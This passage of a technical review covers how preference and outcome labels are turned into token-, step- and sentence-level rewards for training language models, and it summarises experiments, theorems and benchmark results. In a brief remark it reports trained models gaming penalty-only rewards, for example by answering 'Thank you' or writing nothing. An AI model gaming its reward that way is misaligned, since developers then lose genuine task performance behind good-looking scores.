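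In MultiSpanQA and the two summary datasets, the label for a whole text is derived from the labels for its parts. A passage is positive because it contains a marked answer, and a summary is bad because a program altered a sentence in it. The assumed rule therefore holds exactly, which nobody can guarantee for human preferences. Even so, recovery on WikiCatSum was only 43%.

### Training language models on the recovered scores

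Makhija and colleagues also used FRACTAL's scores as rewards for training language models. On PRM800K, 24.17% of the resulting model's final answers were correct, compared with 18.93% after training with one reward per response. The gain is substantial, but as in the experiments by Early and colleagues, it doesn't show that the step scores were accurate. They also didn't compare this model with one trained on the human step labels.

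On QA-Feedback, the ROUGE score rose from 42.85 to 43.22. The first version of the paper reported 48.96 for training on preferences, 49.04 for FRACTAL and 49.12 for human segment labels. If human labels improve ROUGE by only 0.16 points, ROUGE is a poor way to tell accurate sentence scores from inaccurate ones.

The published paper adds a test in which a language model, Claude 3 Opus, chose the more relevant of two answers. According to the table and its description in the text, the preference-trained baseline's answer was rated more relevant on 62.7% of questions and FRACTAL's on 37.3%. Makhija and colleagues nevertheless describe the downstream results as an improvement, citing only ROUGE and the PRM800K accuracy. They may have swapped the two numbers, but neither the main text nor the appendices mention an error, and the table in the first version of the paper doesn't have this column.

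In an appendix, Makhija and colleagues compare FRACTAL with Implicit PRM, Yuan and colleagues' method for scoring steps with log-ratios, but give no numbers. They acknowledge that FRACTAL may do worse, and point out that Implicit PRM takes the order of the steps into account, which matters in mathematics, and that Yuan and colleagues used newer and more powerful language models.

### Finding the first wrong step

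Jia and colleagues compared Implicit PRM with their own multiple instance method, which uses the weighted average described earlier, on ProcessBench, a collection of about 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error. For a wrong solution, the model must identify the first wrong step. For a correct one, it must report no error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on these two groups, so a model that never reports an error scores 0 instead of the 0.5 that a simple average would give it.

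All the methods in this table started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Jia and colleagues trained theirs on 445,000 solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. PQM, the method based on ranking the values of partial solutions, needs extra sampled completions to estimate where the first error is.

| Problems | First errors found by Jia and colleagues' model | Correct solutions it accepted | Its F1 | Implicit PRM's F1 | PQM's F1 |
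|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.2% | 91.7% | 65.7 | 45.2 | 55.7 |
| MATH | 33.4% | 90.6% | 48.7 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4% | 86.1% | 26.2 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 11.3% | 84.6% | 19.9 | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| Average | | | 40.2 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

The multiple instance method scores best on average, but its advantage comes from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems, it found the first error in 11% of wrong solutions and reported errors in 15% of correct ones. Implicit PRM and PQM both scored higher there. Jia and colleagues had also used the marked errors in the MATH problems to choose a setting for their method and thresholds for the other two. Excluding the MATH problems reduces their method's average lead over PQM from 2.1 points to 1.0.

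One possible cause of the low scores is that a right answer doesn't prove that every step was right. To remove this problem, Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, labelled each one as wrong if people had marked any error in it, and trained only on these whole-solution labels. The average F1 was 64.3, close to that of a model trained on every step label. But they also switched to a different language model and different solutions, so the better labels may not explain the whole increase from 40.2.

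A further experiment suggests that they account for little of it. Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and kept the label "correct". At 20%, F1 fell only to 62.0. But real flawed solutions with right answers could do more harm than these replacements. If one kind of mistake regularly leads to the right answer, the training labels will consistently mark solutions containing it as correct.

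Jia and colleagues also tested the method outside mathematics, on questions from 14 fields including law, chemistry and psychology. Training on 67,337 whole-solution labels gave an F1 of 46.0, nearly as good as the 49.5 from training on the step labels. Neither model was reliable, though. Both found the first error in about 76% of flawed solutions, but they accepted only 33% and 36% of the correct ones, respectively. Here too, the whole-solution labels had been calculated from the step labels, so the one-fault rule held exactly.

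*FreePRM* (2025) similarly trains on final answers and tests on the first errors in ProcessBench. None of these experiments on mathematical errors trains on human preferences between solutions.

### Hardly any tests of single tokens

Sentences and steps are much larger than tokens, and no experiment described so far has trained a model on whole-response labels alone and then measured, over a large sample, how well its token scores agree with human labels. FiRA would have allowed a similar test because people rated every word, but Makhija and colleagues combined the word ratings into sentence ratings before testing.

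*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) comes closest in its training method. Its model, HaMI, detects hallucinations by treating a response as a bag of tokens. HaMI uses the language model's internal state to give each token a hallucination score, then selects roughly the top-scoring tenth. Training pushes the average score of the selected tokens up in wrong responses and down in correct ones. GPT-4.1 labeled each response by checking it against a reference answer.

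Niu and colleagues report AUCs of 0.774 to 0.903 for separating wrong responses from correct ones with HaMI, but they show which tokens it selects in only one example. In four comparisons, HaMI's token selection raised the AUC by only 0.007 to 0.030 over always using the last token. Because of context leakage, a model can detect a wrong response from the last token without locating the mistake. HaMI's loss also penalizes differences between neighbouring tokens' scores, and Niu and colleagues note that the selected tokens may be near the relevant answer rather than exactly on it.

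Work on DPO shows the same imbalance. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the original source of the example with the wrong token "13", measures whole-response rewards on a held-out set of comparisons but illustrates token rewards with only that pair. Zhao and colleagues reported the overlap between early and late token weights across many tokens, but this measures how stable the weights are, not whether they are right.

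Testing is difficult partly because suitable labels are scarce. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public benchmark of its kind with human labels detailed enough for token-level testing. In RAGTruth, people marked the hallucinated passages in responses based on supplied documents. For a second dataset, *CORTEX* had only sentence labels from GPT-4o, so it counted every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its token labels from models such as GPT-5.

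Even RAGTruth mostly marks phrases. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 hallucinated passages in RAGTruth's 17,790 responses. The passages have a median length of five tokens, and only 10.5% are single tokens. Together they contain about 5% of all tokens.

The human labels also miss many hallucinations. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth responses increased the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. If the new labels are right, about 90% of a perfect detector's findings would count as false alarms under the original labels.

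## Judging dense reward models by what they assume

Few researchers have checked token scores against known faults, but many have trained language models on such scores and found that the responses improved. They usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (normally another language model) prefers the trained model's response to another model's. A win rate measures the quality of finished responses. Its implications for blame depend on how a method turns whole-response labels into scores for parts of a response.

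### Rewards for segments and sentences

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score segments of a few tokens, because fragments such as "Brit" and "cod" mean little alone. They start a new segment wherever the original language model's next-token distribution has high entropy. The reward model scores each segment given everything before it, and the average segment score goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. Because a score can depend on the whole prefix, preference labels don't determine how to divide the credit among segments. The division therefore depends on the network's design and training.

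Averaging also leaves the overall level of the segment scores undetermined. Adding 5 to every segment's score adds 5 to both averages in a comparison, so the loss stays the same. But Yin and colleagues train the language model to maximise the sum of the segment scores, where the same change adds 5 for each extra segment and so rewards longer responses. Before this training, they rescale the scores by subtracting the mean score for each relative position in a response and dividing by the typical spread at that position.

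On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained with this rescaling reached a length-adjusted win rate of 31.1%, compared with 19.6% without rescaling and 17.3% with a single mean and spread for all positions. An ordinary whole-response reward gave 27.1%, so segment rewards lose their advantage if the same learned scores are scaled differently for training. The free constant can't explain the whole difference, since subtracting a single mean also removes that constant.

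*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* defines a sentence's score as the change it makes to the reward model's output. Let Rᵢ be the output after sentence i, and R₀ the output for the prompt alone. The total for a response with n sentences is

r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)

where the wᵢ are learned attention weights. If all the weights equal w, the intermediate outputs cancel and the total is w(Rₙ − R₀), which is an ordinary reward model. In general, collecting the terms shows that the output after an unfinished response, Rᵢ, counts towards the total with a factor of wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁. Preference labels therefore influence the intermediate outputs only to the extent that neighbouring sentences have different weights. The network is free to learn equal weights, so the labels alone still don't rule out arbitrary sentence scores.

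### Log-ratios as rewards

Lafuente-Mercado (2026) explains in *ARCA* that Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) treats the token log-ratios of a DPO model as rewards for further reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues' Implicit PRM uses the same ratios to score steps. Both methods add the ratios up. The reference model, β and whatever DPO generalised from its training pairs determine which of the equivalent token-level assignments they use.

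Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use log-ratios as weights instead. They first train a model with ordinary DPO and compute its log-ratio r̂ for every token in the preference data. They then train a second model with a modified DPO loss, which multiplies the second model's log-ratio for each token by 1 + αr̂ in the preferred response and 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one. With α = 0.5, a token with r̂ = 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. An AI reward model chose the training pairs by picking the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

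In ordinary DPO, the unknown normalising term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. With these unequal token weights, a difference remains. Zhu and colleagues drop it because it doesn't depend on the model being trained and so can't change which direction raises the predicted preference. That argument works for a single pair, but it fails when the model has to match a percentage. If 73% of judges prefer a response, the log-odds are about 1. If the dropped difference is 0.5, the rest of the formula should equal 0.5, but training without the difference pushes it towards 1. The weighted scores therefore no longer add up to the reward in the preference model that the derivation started from.

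### Dividing up a finished score

Other methods keep the reward model unchanged and divide up its score for the finished response. RED spreads that score over the tokens, SCAR uses Shapley values, and ABC uses the reward model's attention weights. Each method divides the score by a rule that does not come from the preference labels.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the score among sentences and then among tokens. They replace each sentence with several variants and record how much the reward model's score and the sentence's embedding change. From these changes they estimate an influence vector vᵢ, the direction in which changes to sentence i raise the score fastest. A formula borrowed from bargaining theory turns the vectors into positive numbers uᵢ, and sentence i receives

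rᵢ = (uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ) · R

where R is the score of the whole response. A small network, trained along with the language model, then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens.

Because the shares are positive, every sentence gets the same sign as the total, so a response with a positive score can't contain a sentence with a negative one. The formula can also give the largest credit to the worst sentence. If the influence vectors are at right angles to each other, the bargaining condition for sentence i is |vᵢ|²cᵢ = 1/cᵢ, where cᵢ is its bargaining coefficient, so cᵢ = 1/|vᵢ| and uᵢ = |vᵢ|²cᵢ = |vᵢ|. The share then depends on how strongly the score reacts to changes in the sentence, regardless of whether the sentence helps or harms.

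Suppose a response scores +2. Replacing its first sentence lowers the score by 1, and replacing its second raises the score by 3. Both replacements change the embeddings by the same amount. The second sentence's influence vector is then three times as long as the first's, so the helpful first sentence gets +0.5 and the harmful second sentence gets +1.5.

Chen and colleagues chose their rule to make training stable, and they don't claim to recover the judge's reasons. They call it "ill-posed" to derive token rewards directly from one score for the whole response.

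ARCA, Lafuente-Mercado's own method, is for language models trained through an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an otherwise fixed model. It measures how far the adapter moves the model's internal state at each token and converts these distances into weights that sum to 1. Each token receives its weight times the whole response's advantage. ARCA learns from automatic checks of mathematical answers, not preferences, but the weighting would work with any whole-response reward. A high weight means that training has changed the model a lot at that token, which may not be where the answer went wrong.

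| Method | What it scores | How scores combine | What selects one assignment | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment rewards | Short segments | Average (sum in later training) | Network and rescaling | 31.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.1% for whole-response rewards |
| Sentence rewards | Sentences | Weighted sum | Learned attention weights | Beat whole-response rewards on 58.5% of prompts |
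| RTO, Implicit PRM | Tokens or steps | Sum | Reference model, β and DPO's generalisation | Implicit PRM: average F1 of 32.5 for finding first errors |
| TGDPO | Tokens | Weighted sum of log-ratios | An earlier DPO model | 34.3% on Arena-Hard, against 30.4% for DPO |
| RED, SCAR | Tokens or phrases | Shares of the final score | Rule for dividing the score | SCAR won 43.1% and lost 48.1% against S2T-RLHF |
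| S2T-RLHF | Sentences, then tokens | Shares of the final score | Sensitivity to changed sentences | Won 53.0% and lost 36.5% against ordinary RLHF |
| ARCA | Tokens | Weights times one advantage | Size of the adapter's effect | 59.0% of mathematics problems, against 62.0% for equal weights |

The results in the last column come from different models, judges and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only the Implicit PRM result is based on comparing scores with known errors.

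### The case for dense rewards

The main argument for dense rewards is that they reduce noise, so a model can learn from fewer samples. Suppose a response has 20 sentences whose scores vary independently, each with a variance of 1. If every sentence gets the total score as its credit, the variance of that credit is 20. With separate scores, a sentence needs credit only for itself and what follows, because it can't affect earlier sentences. The variance then falls from 20 for the first sentence to 1 for the last, with an average of 10.5.

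The most informative experiments use the same reward model in two ways, giving the language model its rewards separately or combining them into one score. With the sentence-level method, response scores rose faster in training when the language model received the sentence rewards separately than when it received their total. The resulting model also won 55.8% of comparisons against the one trained on totals. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with segment rewards, which led to a win rate of 31.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when given separately and 27.2% when combined, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. So something about dividing the reward helps training.

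Smaller units aren't always better, though. Yin and colleagues trained separate reward models for units of different sizes and used each to train the same language model.

| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |

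Token rewards did worse than whole-response rewards on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. With a different starting model, Llama-3-8B, token rewards did better than whole-response rewards, 26.0% against 18.7%, and segment rewards reached 30.4%. Yin and colleagues suggest that segments provide frequent feedback but are still long enough to mean something.

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for sentences. In their experiments, dividing the score among sentences made early training more stable, whereas adjusting token weights alone mostly helped later on. Zhu and colleagues report that their method, TGDPO, achieved win rates up to 6.2 points higher than the best earlier method on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. When they trained until the loss stopped falling, TGDPO still scored 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while ordinary DPO dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%.

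The evidence for ARCA is weaker. The model trained with ARCA solved 59.0% of 200 mathematics problems on the first attempt, six problems fewer than the model trained with equal weighting. With four attempts, it solved one more. Each method had a single training run, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Some of the reported gains are on tasks that use only the total score for each response, so a model could do equally well with its sentence scores rearranged. The sentence-level model predicted preferences 2.7% more accurately than an ordinary reward model on the RewardBench test, and it was better at picking the best of several finished responses.

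### Good training from the wrong blame

Reinforcement learning normally credits a token with its own score plus all later ones. Potential shaping changes this sum by −Φ(h) for every token that could follow prefix h, so the order of those tokens stays the same. Moving the whole penalty from "12" to "28" in the shirt example therefore doesn't change the best policy, and the model can still learn to avoid "12" because the sum for "12" includes the later penalty.

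Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove the related result that if the advantages of any policy, even a bad one, are used as rewards, the best policy for these rewards is also the best policy for the original reward. This holds because a new policy's expected total of these advantages equals its expected original reward minus the old policy's expected reward, which doesn't depend on the new policy.

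Different policies have different advantages, which assign blame to different tokens, but training on any of these assignments leads to the same best policy. Training an excellent model on one of them therefore doesn't show which assignment, if any, matches the judge's reasons.

The result doesn't extend to every plausible score. Many developers reward each token with the value after it, without subtracting the value before it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that this can select a policy whose expected reward is at least a third below the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. To see how such a failure can happen, suppose a model can write "a", which finishes a response worth 1, or "b", which leads to a response worth 0.6 after two more tokens. The values after the tokens add up to 1 for the first response and 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 for the second, so the worse response scores higher. If the policy chooses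 "a" and "b" equally often, the value of the prompt is 0.8. The advantages then add up to +0.2 for the first response and −0.2 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues bears on the same inference. They took token rewards from two DPO models with different settings of β. The two models had clearly different win rates on AlpacaEval 2, 41.7% and 34.8%. But the new models trained with their token rewards in TGDPO scored 43.9% and 42.8%, and both scored 34.3% on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the quality of the token rewards. If they are right that one set was worse, the difference barely affected the final win rates. If the two sets were about equally good, the experiment doesn't test robustness to bad blame. Either way, the win rates don't show that either set blamed the right tokens. A better test would be to shuffle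 the rewards among the tokens of each response and train again.

Wrong blame can also make training worse, even where the best policy is unchanged in theory. As a control, the sentence-level study scored each sentence by the change in an ordinary reward model's output. These changes sum to the ordinary total minus the prompt's score, so this is potential shaping. The language model trained with the sentence-level method beat the one trained on these changes on 76.5% of prompts, but beat the one trained on the ordinary total on only 58.5%. It beat a model with no reinforcement learning on 79.1%, so the control seems to have learned very little. An ordinary reward model's outputs are unreliable in the middle of a response, and a training run of limited length is too short to average out the errors.

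Assigning blame correctly doesn't guarantee good training either. Even if every penalty is accurate, a model that receives only penalties can avoid them all by writing nothing. The models in experiments by Cheng and colleagues similarly learned to answer "Thank you".

### When training needs only the totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also ask how much harder it is to learn good behaviour from whole-run labels than from step labels. They study a decision problem with H steps, where each step's reward depends on the current state and action, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner has n runs, each labelled only with its total reward, and a list of |𝓡| candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate r̂ whose totals best fit the labels.

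Their Theorem 1 concerns the expected total reward of a policy π, written J(π) for the true rewards and Ĵ(π) for the learned ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^{3/2} √(C(π) log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

C(π) is the coverage condition. For each state and action, we divide how often π reaches that state and takes that action by how often the policy that produced the data does. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If the data never include a step that π takes, C(π) is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

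Surprisingly, the data need to cover only single steps, not whole runs. In a maze, for example, a new policy may join the first half of one recorded route to the second half of another, even if no recorded run took that route. A learned reward could have large errors in the first half of each recorded route that cancel against errors in the second half, and those errors might not cancel on the new route.

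The proof shows that this can't happen often. When many routes lead into a room and many lead out, the recorded runs already mix them. If the errors on the routes into the room differed much, the learned rewards would get some recorded totals wrong. So the errors before the room must be nearly the same for every common route, and the errors after it must cancel them. This is potential shaping again, with the shared error as the room's potential. The learned rewards can be far off at every step and still predict the total for a new route.

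For preference labels with Bradley-Terry noise, their Theorem 4 gives a similar bound on the error in the difference between two totals, with an extra factor of V e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total reward. The exponential appears because judgments are nearly unanimous when the gap is large, so they give little information about its size. With V = 3, e^{2V} is about 400.

From these results, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step labels, apart from factors that grow as powers of H. The upper bound on the number of labels needed grows with H³, which is 125 million for a 500-token response, though practical methods may need far fewer labels.

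The coverage condition also loses its main benefit when applied to text. Each prefix is a separate state, so the last state of a response contains the whole response, and C(π) becomes the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities of writing a complete response. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely, the model writes that response 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, times as often as before, and the number of labels in the bound grows by the same factor. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this for token-level language models and expect larger benefits in areas such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state. Standard guarantees for step labels require the same kind of coverage, so the comparison between the two kinds of label still applies to text.

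The theorem explains why dense rewards can be useful without being identifiable. To get good behaviour, developers need correct total rewards for the responses the new model will write, and the theorem guarantees those totals even if the individual step rewards are wrong.

### Why reweighting has no such guarantee

ARCA redistributes credit by multiplying one advantage by token weights, and so does S2T-RLHF in practice. Even when the weights sum to 1, a two-token example shows that this can favour the wrong choice, because the weights can depend on the whole response while each token's update uses only its own share of the credit.

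Suppose the first token is A or B and the second is C or D, with all four responses equally likely. Their average reward is 0, so each response's reward is also its advantage. A weighting method gives the first token 10% of the advantage when the second token is C, and 90% when it is D.

| Response | Advantage | Weight of first token | Credit for first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | +4 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
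| AD | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| BC | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| BD | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Responses that start with A have an average advantage of +1, and those that start with B average −1, so training should make A more likely. Equal weights would do this, with an average credit of +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With the weights in the table, A gets most of the blame when its response fails and little of the credit when it succeeds. Its average credit is therefore −0.7, compared with −0.5 for B, and the update makes A less likely.

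The problem persists after the first update. If the two endings remain equally likely, the credit for A stays 0.2 below the credit for B, however often the model writes A, because subtracting a new average reward lowers both by the same amount. Repeated updates would eventually eliminate A, the better start. The model can avoid this by also learning to write C after A, but only if it does so before it has nearly stopped writing A.

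Potential shaping avoids the problem because Φ(h) depends only on the prefix and shifts every option at that point equally. With reweighting, the weight for the first token depends on what comes later, so it changes the comparison between A and B. Lafuente-Mercado acknowledges that reweighting biases the updates, but argues that the reduction in noise may be worth it. That can be true in a given application, but it has to be shown by experiment.

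### Editing and filtering flagged tokens

Some uses of token scores depend on each token's score, so a change that preserves the totals can still do damage. Editing is the simplest case. If a method puts all the blame for the shirt response on "12", a program that corrects only the flagged token produces "25% of 40 is 10, so it costs 28 dollars." The final price is still wrong, so a judge who reads only the price would still reject the response.

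Filtering has the same weakness. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use the log-ratios of a small DPO model to choose which tokens a larger model should learn from. Their method, SePO, trains only on the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. They report that it outperforms competing methods on three benchmarks.

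A token's log-ratio can differ from its reward by a potential-shaping term. These terms cancel when summed over a whole response, but they can change which tokens a filter selects. In the earlier table of three ways to score a three-token response, for example, the totals are the same, but a filter that keeps the lowest-scoring third would keep a different token from each row. SePO's results show that its selection is useful for training, but they don't show that the selected tokens decided the judgments.

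### Explaining a judgment

Token scores can explain a rejection only if they match the judge's reasons. The evidence that they do consists mainly of example responses coloured by score. Yin and colleagues show a response about earthquakes that repeats one sentence several times. Their segment model consistently gives the repetitions low rewards, while the token model still gives some of the repeated tokens high rewards. In a response about Buddhism, the token model highlights only parts of words such as "meditation" and "compassion", which would make a poor explanation even if the scores were useful for training.

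The sentence-level study likewise shows a single response to a student considering dropping out. Its model gives high scores to two sentences of practical advice and a low score to a complaint that school is dull. One such example can't show whether the judges in the training data objected to such complaints or preferred other responses for different reasons, even if the scores look sensible.

### Reusing scores after the model changes

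A score that was right for one policy may be wrong for the next. In the earlier example with the starts "a" and "b", the original policy's advantages are −0.3 for "a" and +0.3 for "b", and a good ending gets +0.8 after "a" and +0.2 after "b". If further training teaches the model to recover from "a", the old scores still work as rewards, since a good response's scores add up to +0.5 with either start.

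The scores no longer work as separate judgments of tokens. A filter that removes responses starting with "a" because of its −0.3 score would discard a start that is now as good as the other. A program can make the same mistake during writing if it chooses the next token by its old score alone and ignores what the new model would write afterwards.

SePO reuses scores in this way. The DPO model that supplies them can be much smaller than the model that learns from the selected tokens, and Yang, Liu and colleagues report improvements for models with up to 16.8 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that scores from one model can help train another. But a larger model may recover from openings after which a smaller one would fail, and the smaller model's scores would not reflect this.

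### Optimising hard against token scores

The harder a developer optimises a language model against token scores, the more likely the model is to produce responses that score well for the wrong reasons. Its responses also move further from those that people judged, which increases C(π) and weakens Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's guarantee even for total scores.

Yin and colleagues found that training a language model on an ordinary reward model's scores helped when the scores were for whole responses but hurt when they were for segments. Training on whole-response scores raised the language model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.9% to 27.1%. Training on segment scores from the same kind of reward model lowered it from 18.9% to 14.4% and shortened the average response from 1,473 characters to 691.

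Chen and colleagues tested higher learning rates and different penalties for drifting from the starting model. Adjusting token weights alone was more prone to early instability than dividing the reward among sentences. Methods that divide the reward among tokens sometimes collapsed at higher learning rates. They attribute this to small errors in the reward model, which very fine divisions can amplify. These experiments don't separate wrong blame from ordinary noise, because nobody labelled which tokens deserved the reward.

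## Information that singles out tokens

Developers can supplement ordinary preference labels by having judges compare specially edited responses, sampling several continuations of the same prefix, or asking people or other models to mark the errors. Each addition removes a different part of the ambiguity about which tokens are to blame.

| Added information | What it settles | What it leaves open | Main cost |
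|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in one place | The effect of one change in its context | How to divide blame between phrases that are bad only together | One edited response per suspected phrase |
| Responses that separate two usual companions | Which of the two is a fault | Pairs that nobody thought to separate | Writing responses to order |
| Continuations sampled from a prefix | The prefix's value under one policy | Which words the judge disliked | Many extra responses |
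| Human labels on passages | Which passages people consider errors | Which error decided the preference | Several minutes per response |
| Marks from a model or checker | Which tokens that source singles out | Whether the judge would agree | Any errors in the source |

### Pairs that differ in one place

Suppose a response introduces an invented citation with "a landmark study found", and judges reject the response. We replace the citation with a real one, change nothing else, and ask judges to compare the two versions. If only 12% prefer the original, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its total 2 points below the edited version's. We then restore the invented citation and delete the introductory phrase. If judges split evenly between this version and the original, the phrase made no difference.

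This works because preference labels determine the difference between the totals of two responses to the same prompt. We don't have to assume anything about how judges combine the parts. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, emphasises that the result is the effect of a particular replacement. Replacing "12" with "10" in the shirt response may raise its total, while replacing it with "13" may change nothing.

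Small effects take many judgments to detect. An effect of 2 points needs about seven judgments for the expected gap from an even split to be twice its standard error, while an effect of 0.2 points needs about 400.

Editing one place at a time can also mislead when two phrases interact. The table gives invented totals for four versions of a response, which contain both phrases A and B, only A, only B, or neither.

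| Version | Only B is bad | Either one spoils the response | Bad only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B only | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Gain from removing A when both are present | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gain from removing B when both are present | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The errors "12" and "28" in the shirt response are an example of the middle case if the judge checks every number. Correcting only one of them doesn't change the verdict, so neither seems to matter when we edit the rejected response one number at a time. We would have to add each error separately to the correct response to see that both are faults.

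The last case is medical advice that includes both "take the tablet with breakfast" and "take it only at bedtime". Either instruction would be harmless alone, but they contradict each other. Removing either one raises the score by 2 points, so the separate gains add up to 4, although the contradiction lowers the score by only 2. We could blame the later instruction, split the blame equally or call each one a fault. More judgments can't help us choose, because we already know the scores for all four versions (with both instructions, with each one alone and with neither).

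### Training on edited responses

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked Anthropic's Claude-2 to make the rejected responses in an existing preference dataset more helpful with minimal changes. For training, they labelled each edited version as better than the rejected response it came from, without asking a judge. They left out the response that had originally won, so the original preference only determined which response to edit.

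Their reward model averages its token rewards. If the original has T tokens and the edited version has T′, the difference between their scores is

(1/T′ − 1/T) Σ_unchanged r + (1/T′) Σ_new r − (1/T) Σ_old r

where r is a token's reward and the three sums cover the unchanged tokens, the new tokens and the tokens they replaced. If the lengths are equal, the unchanged tokens drop out. But if an edit lengthens a response from 20 tokens to 25, then 18 unchanged tokens with a reward of 1 each lower the difference by 0.18.

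The formula also assumes that an unchanged token gets the same reward in both versions, but the training loss doesn't enforce this. After an edit to "12", every later token has a different prefix, so the reward model can still attach the penalty to "dollars". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that their way of allocating rewards works.

Claude-2 also sometimes made edits in more than one place. In one example, it reworded several parts of an explanation of a machine learning method and added a sentence at the end. A label on such a pair applies to all the changes together.

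The language model trained on the edited data won 51.2% of comparisons against a reference model, up from 46.5% for ordinary RLHF. Adding token rewards raised this only to 51.6%, and each figure has an uncertainty of 1.8 points. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the edited data. The judge was also a Claude model, which may favour the kind of changes that Claude-2 makes. Token rewards did cut the time reinforcement learning took to reach its best performance from four hours to two.

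### Separating phrases that usually occur together

Collecting responses in which "a landmark study found" introduces a real citation is enough to break up a pair of phrases, without a matching edit. If each token type has one score, these responses can supply a missing equation needed to meet the rank condition. Under the one-fault rule, they raise γ above 0 for the phrase.

How developers use these responses matters a great deal. Suppose they add 100 clean responses with the phrase to 1,000 faulty ones. Then 91% of the responses with the phrase are faulty, instead of all of them. In the earlier calculation's random comparisons, where half the responses are faulty, responses with the phrase lose about 70.5% of the time and those with the invented citation lose 75%. Telling these rates apart takes about 760 appearances each of the phrase and the citation.

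In a direct comparison, the same judge would always prefer the version without the invented citation, but would choose at random if only the phrase differed. Five judgments would nearly settle which case applies, because a judge choosing at random would pick a given version all five times only 3% of the time.

It is hard to know which phrases to separate. With 20 suspected phrases, removing one at a time takes 20 edited responses, removing every pair takes another 190, and testing every combination would take more than a million. Responses written for these tests may also differ from ordinary ones in length or style, and a reward model can then learn that difference instead of the phrases' effects.

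### Sampling continuations from a prefix

Developers can estimate how much a token changes the expected result by averaging the scores of sampled continuations before and after it.

*VinePPO* (2024) uses these averages to replace the value network in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The network is supposed to predict the value of each prefix, but in mathematical reasoning it ranked candidate steps barely better than chance. Training with the averages consistently outperformed PPO.

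The sampled averages are unbiased but noisy. A fall from 0.95 to 0 is obvious after a few continuations. Near 0.5, however, a change of 0.05 is only twice the standard error even with about 800 continuations from each prefix.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes a way to find the important tokens without testing every prefix. Its pivotal token search compares the chance of success at the two ends of a segment. If the chance changes by more than a threshold, the search splits the segment and repeats the test on each part until it reaches single tokens. In a 512-token response with one pivotal token, the search tests about 11 prefixes instead of 513. It can miss tokens whose effects cancel, such as one that lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.2 and a later one in the same segment that restores it.

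The Phi-4 team then made preference pairs in which both responses follow the same prefix and consist of a single token. One token raises the chance of success and the other lowers it. DPO can't spread the difference over several tokens, because each response has only one. The label now compares two single tokens instead of two whole responses, which removes the ambiguity about position.

A prefix's value still isn't a fault label. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, a method that labels a solution step correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. If the model often recovers from a mistake, the method will label the mistaken step correct.

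Sampling also requires restarting from the same situation. For ordinary text, the prefix contains nearly everything relevant. However, Zhang warns that feeding the prefix back in doesn't restore the model's exact internal state, and recommends repeating identical runs to measure the resulting noise. For agents that use tools, the text may leave out something essential.

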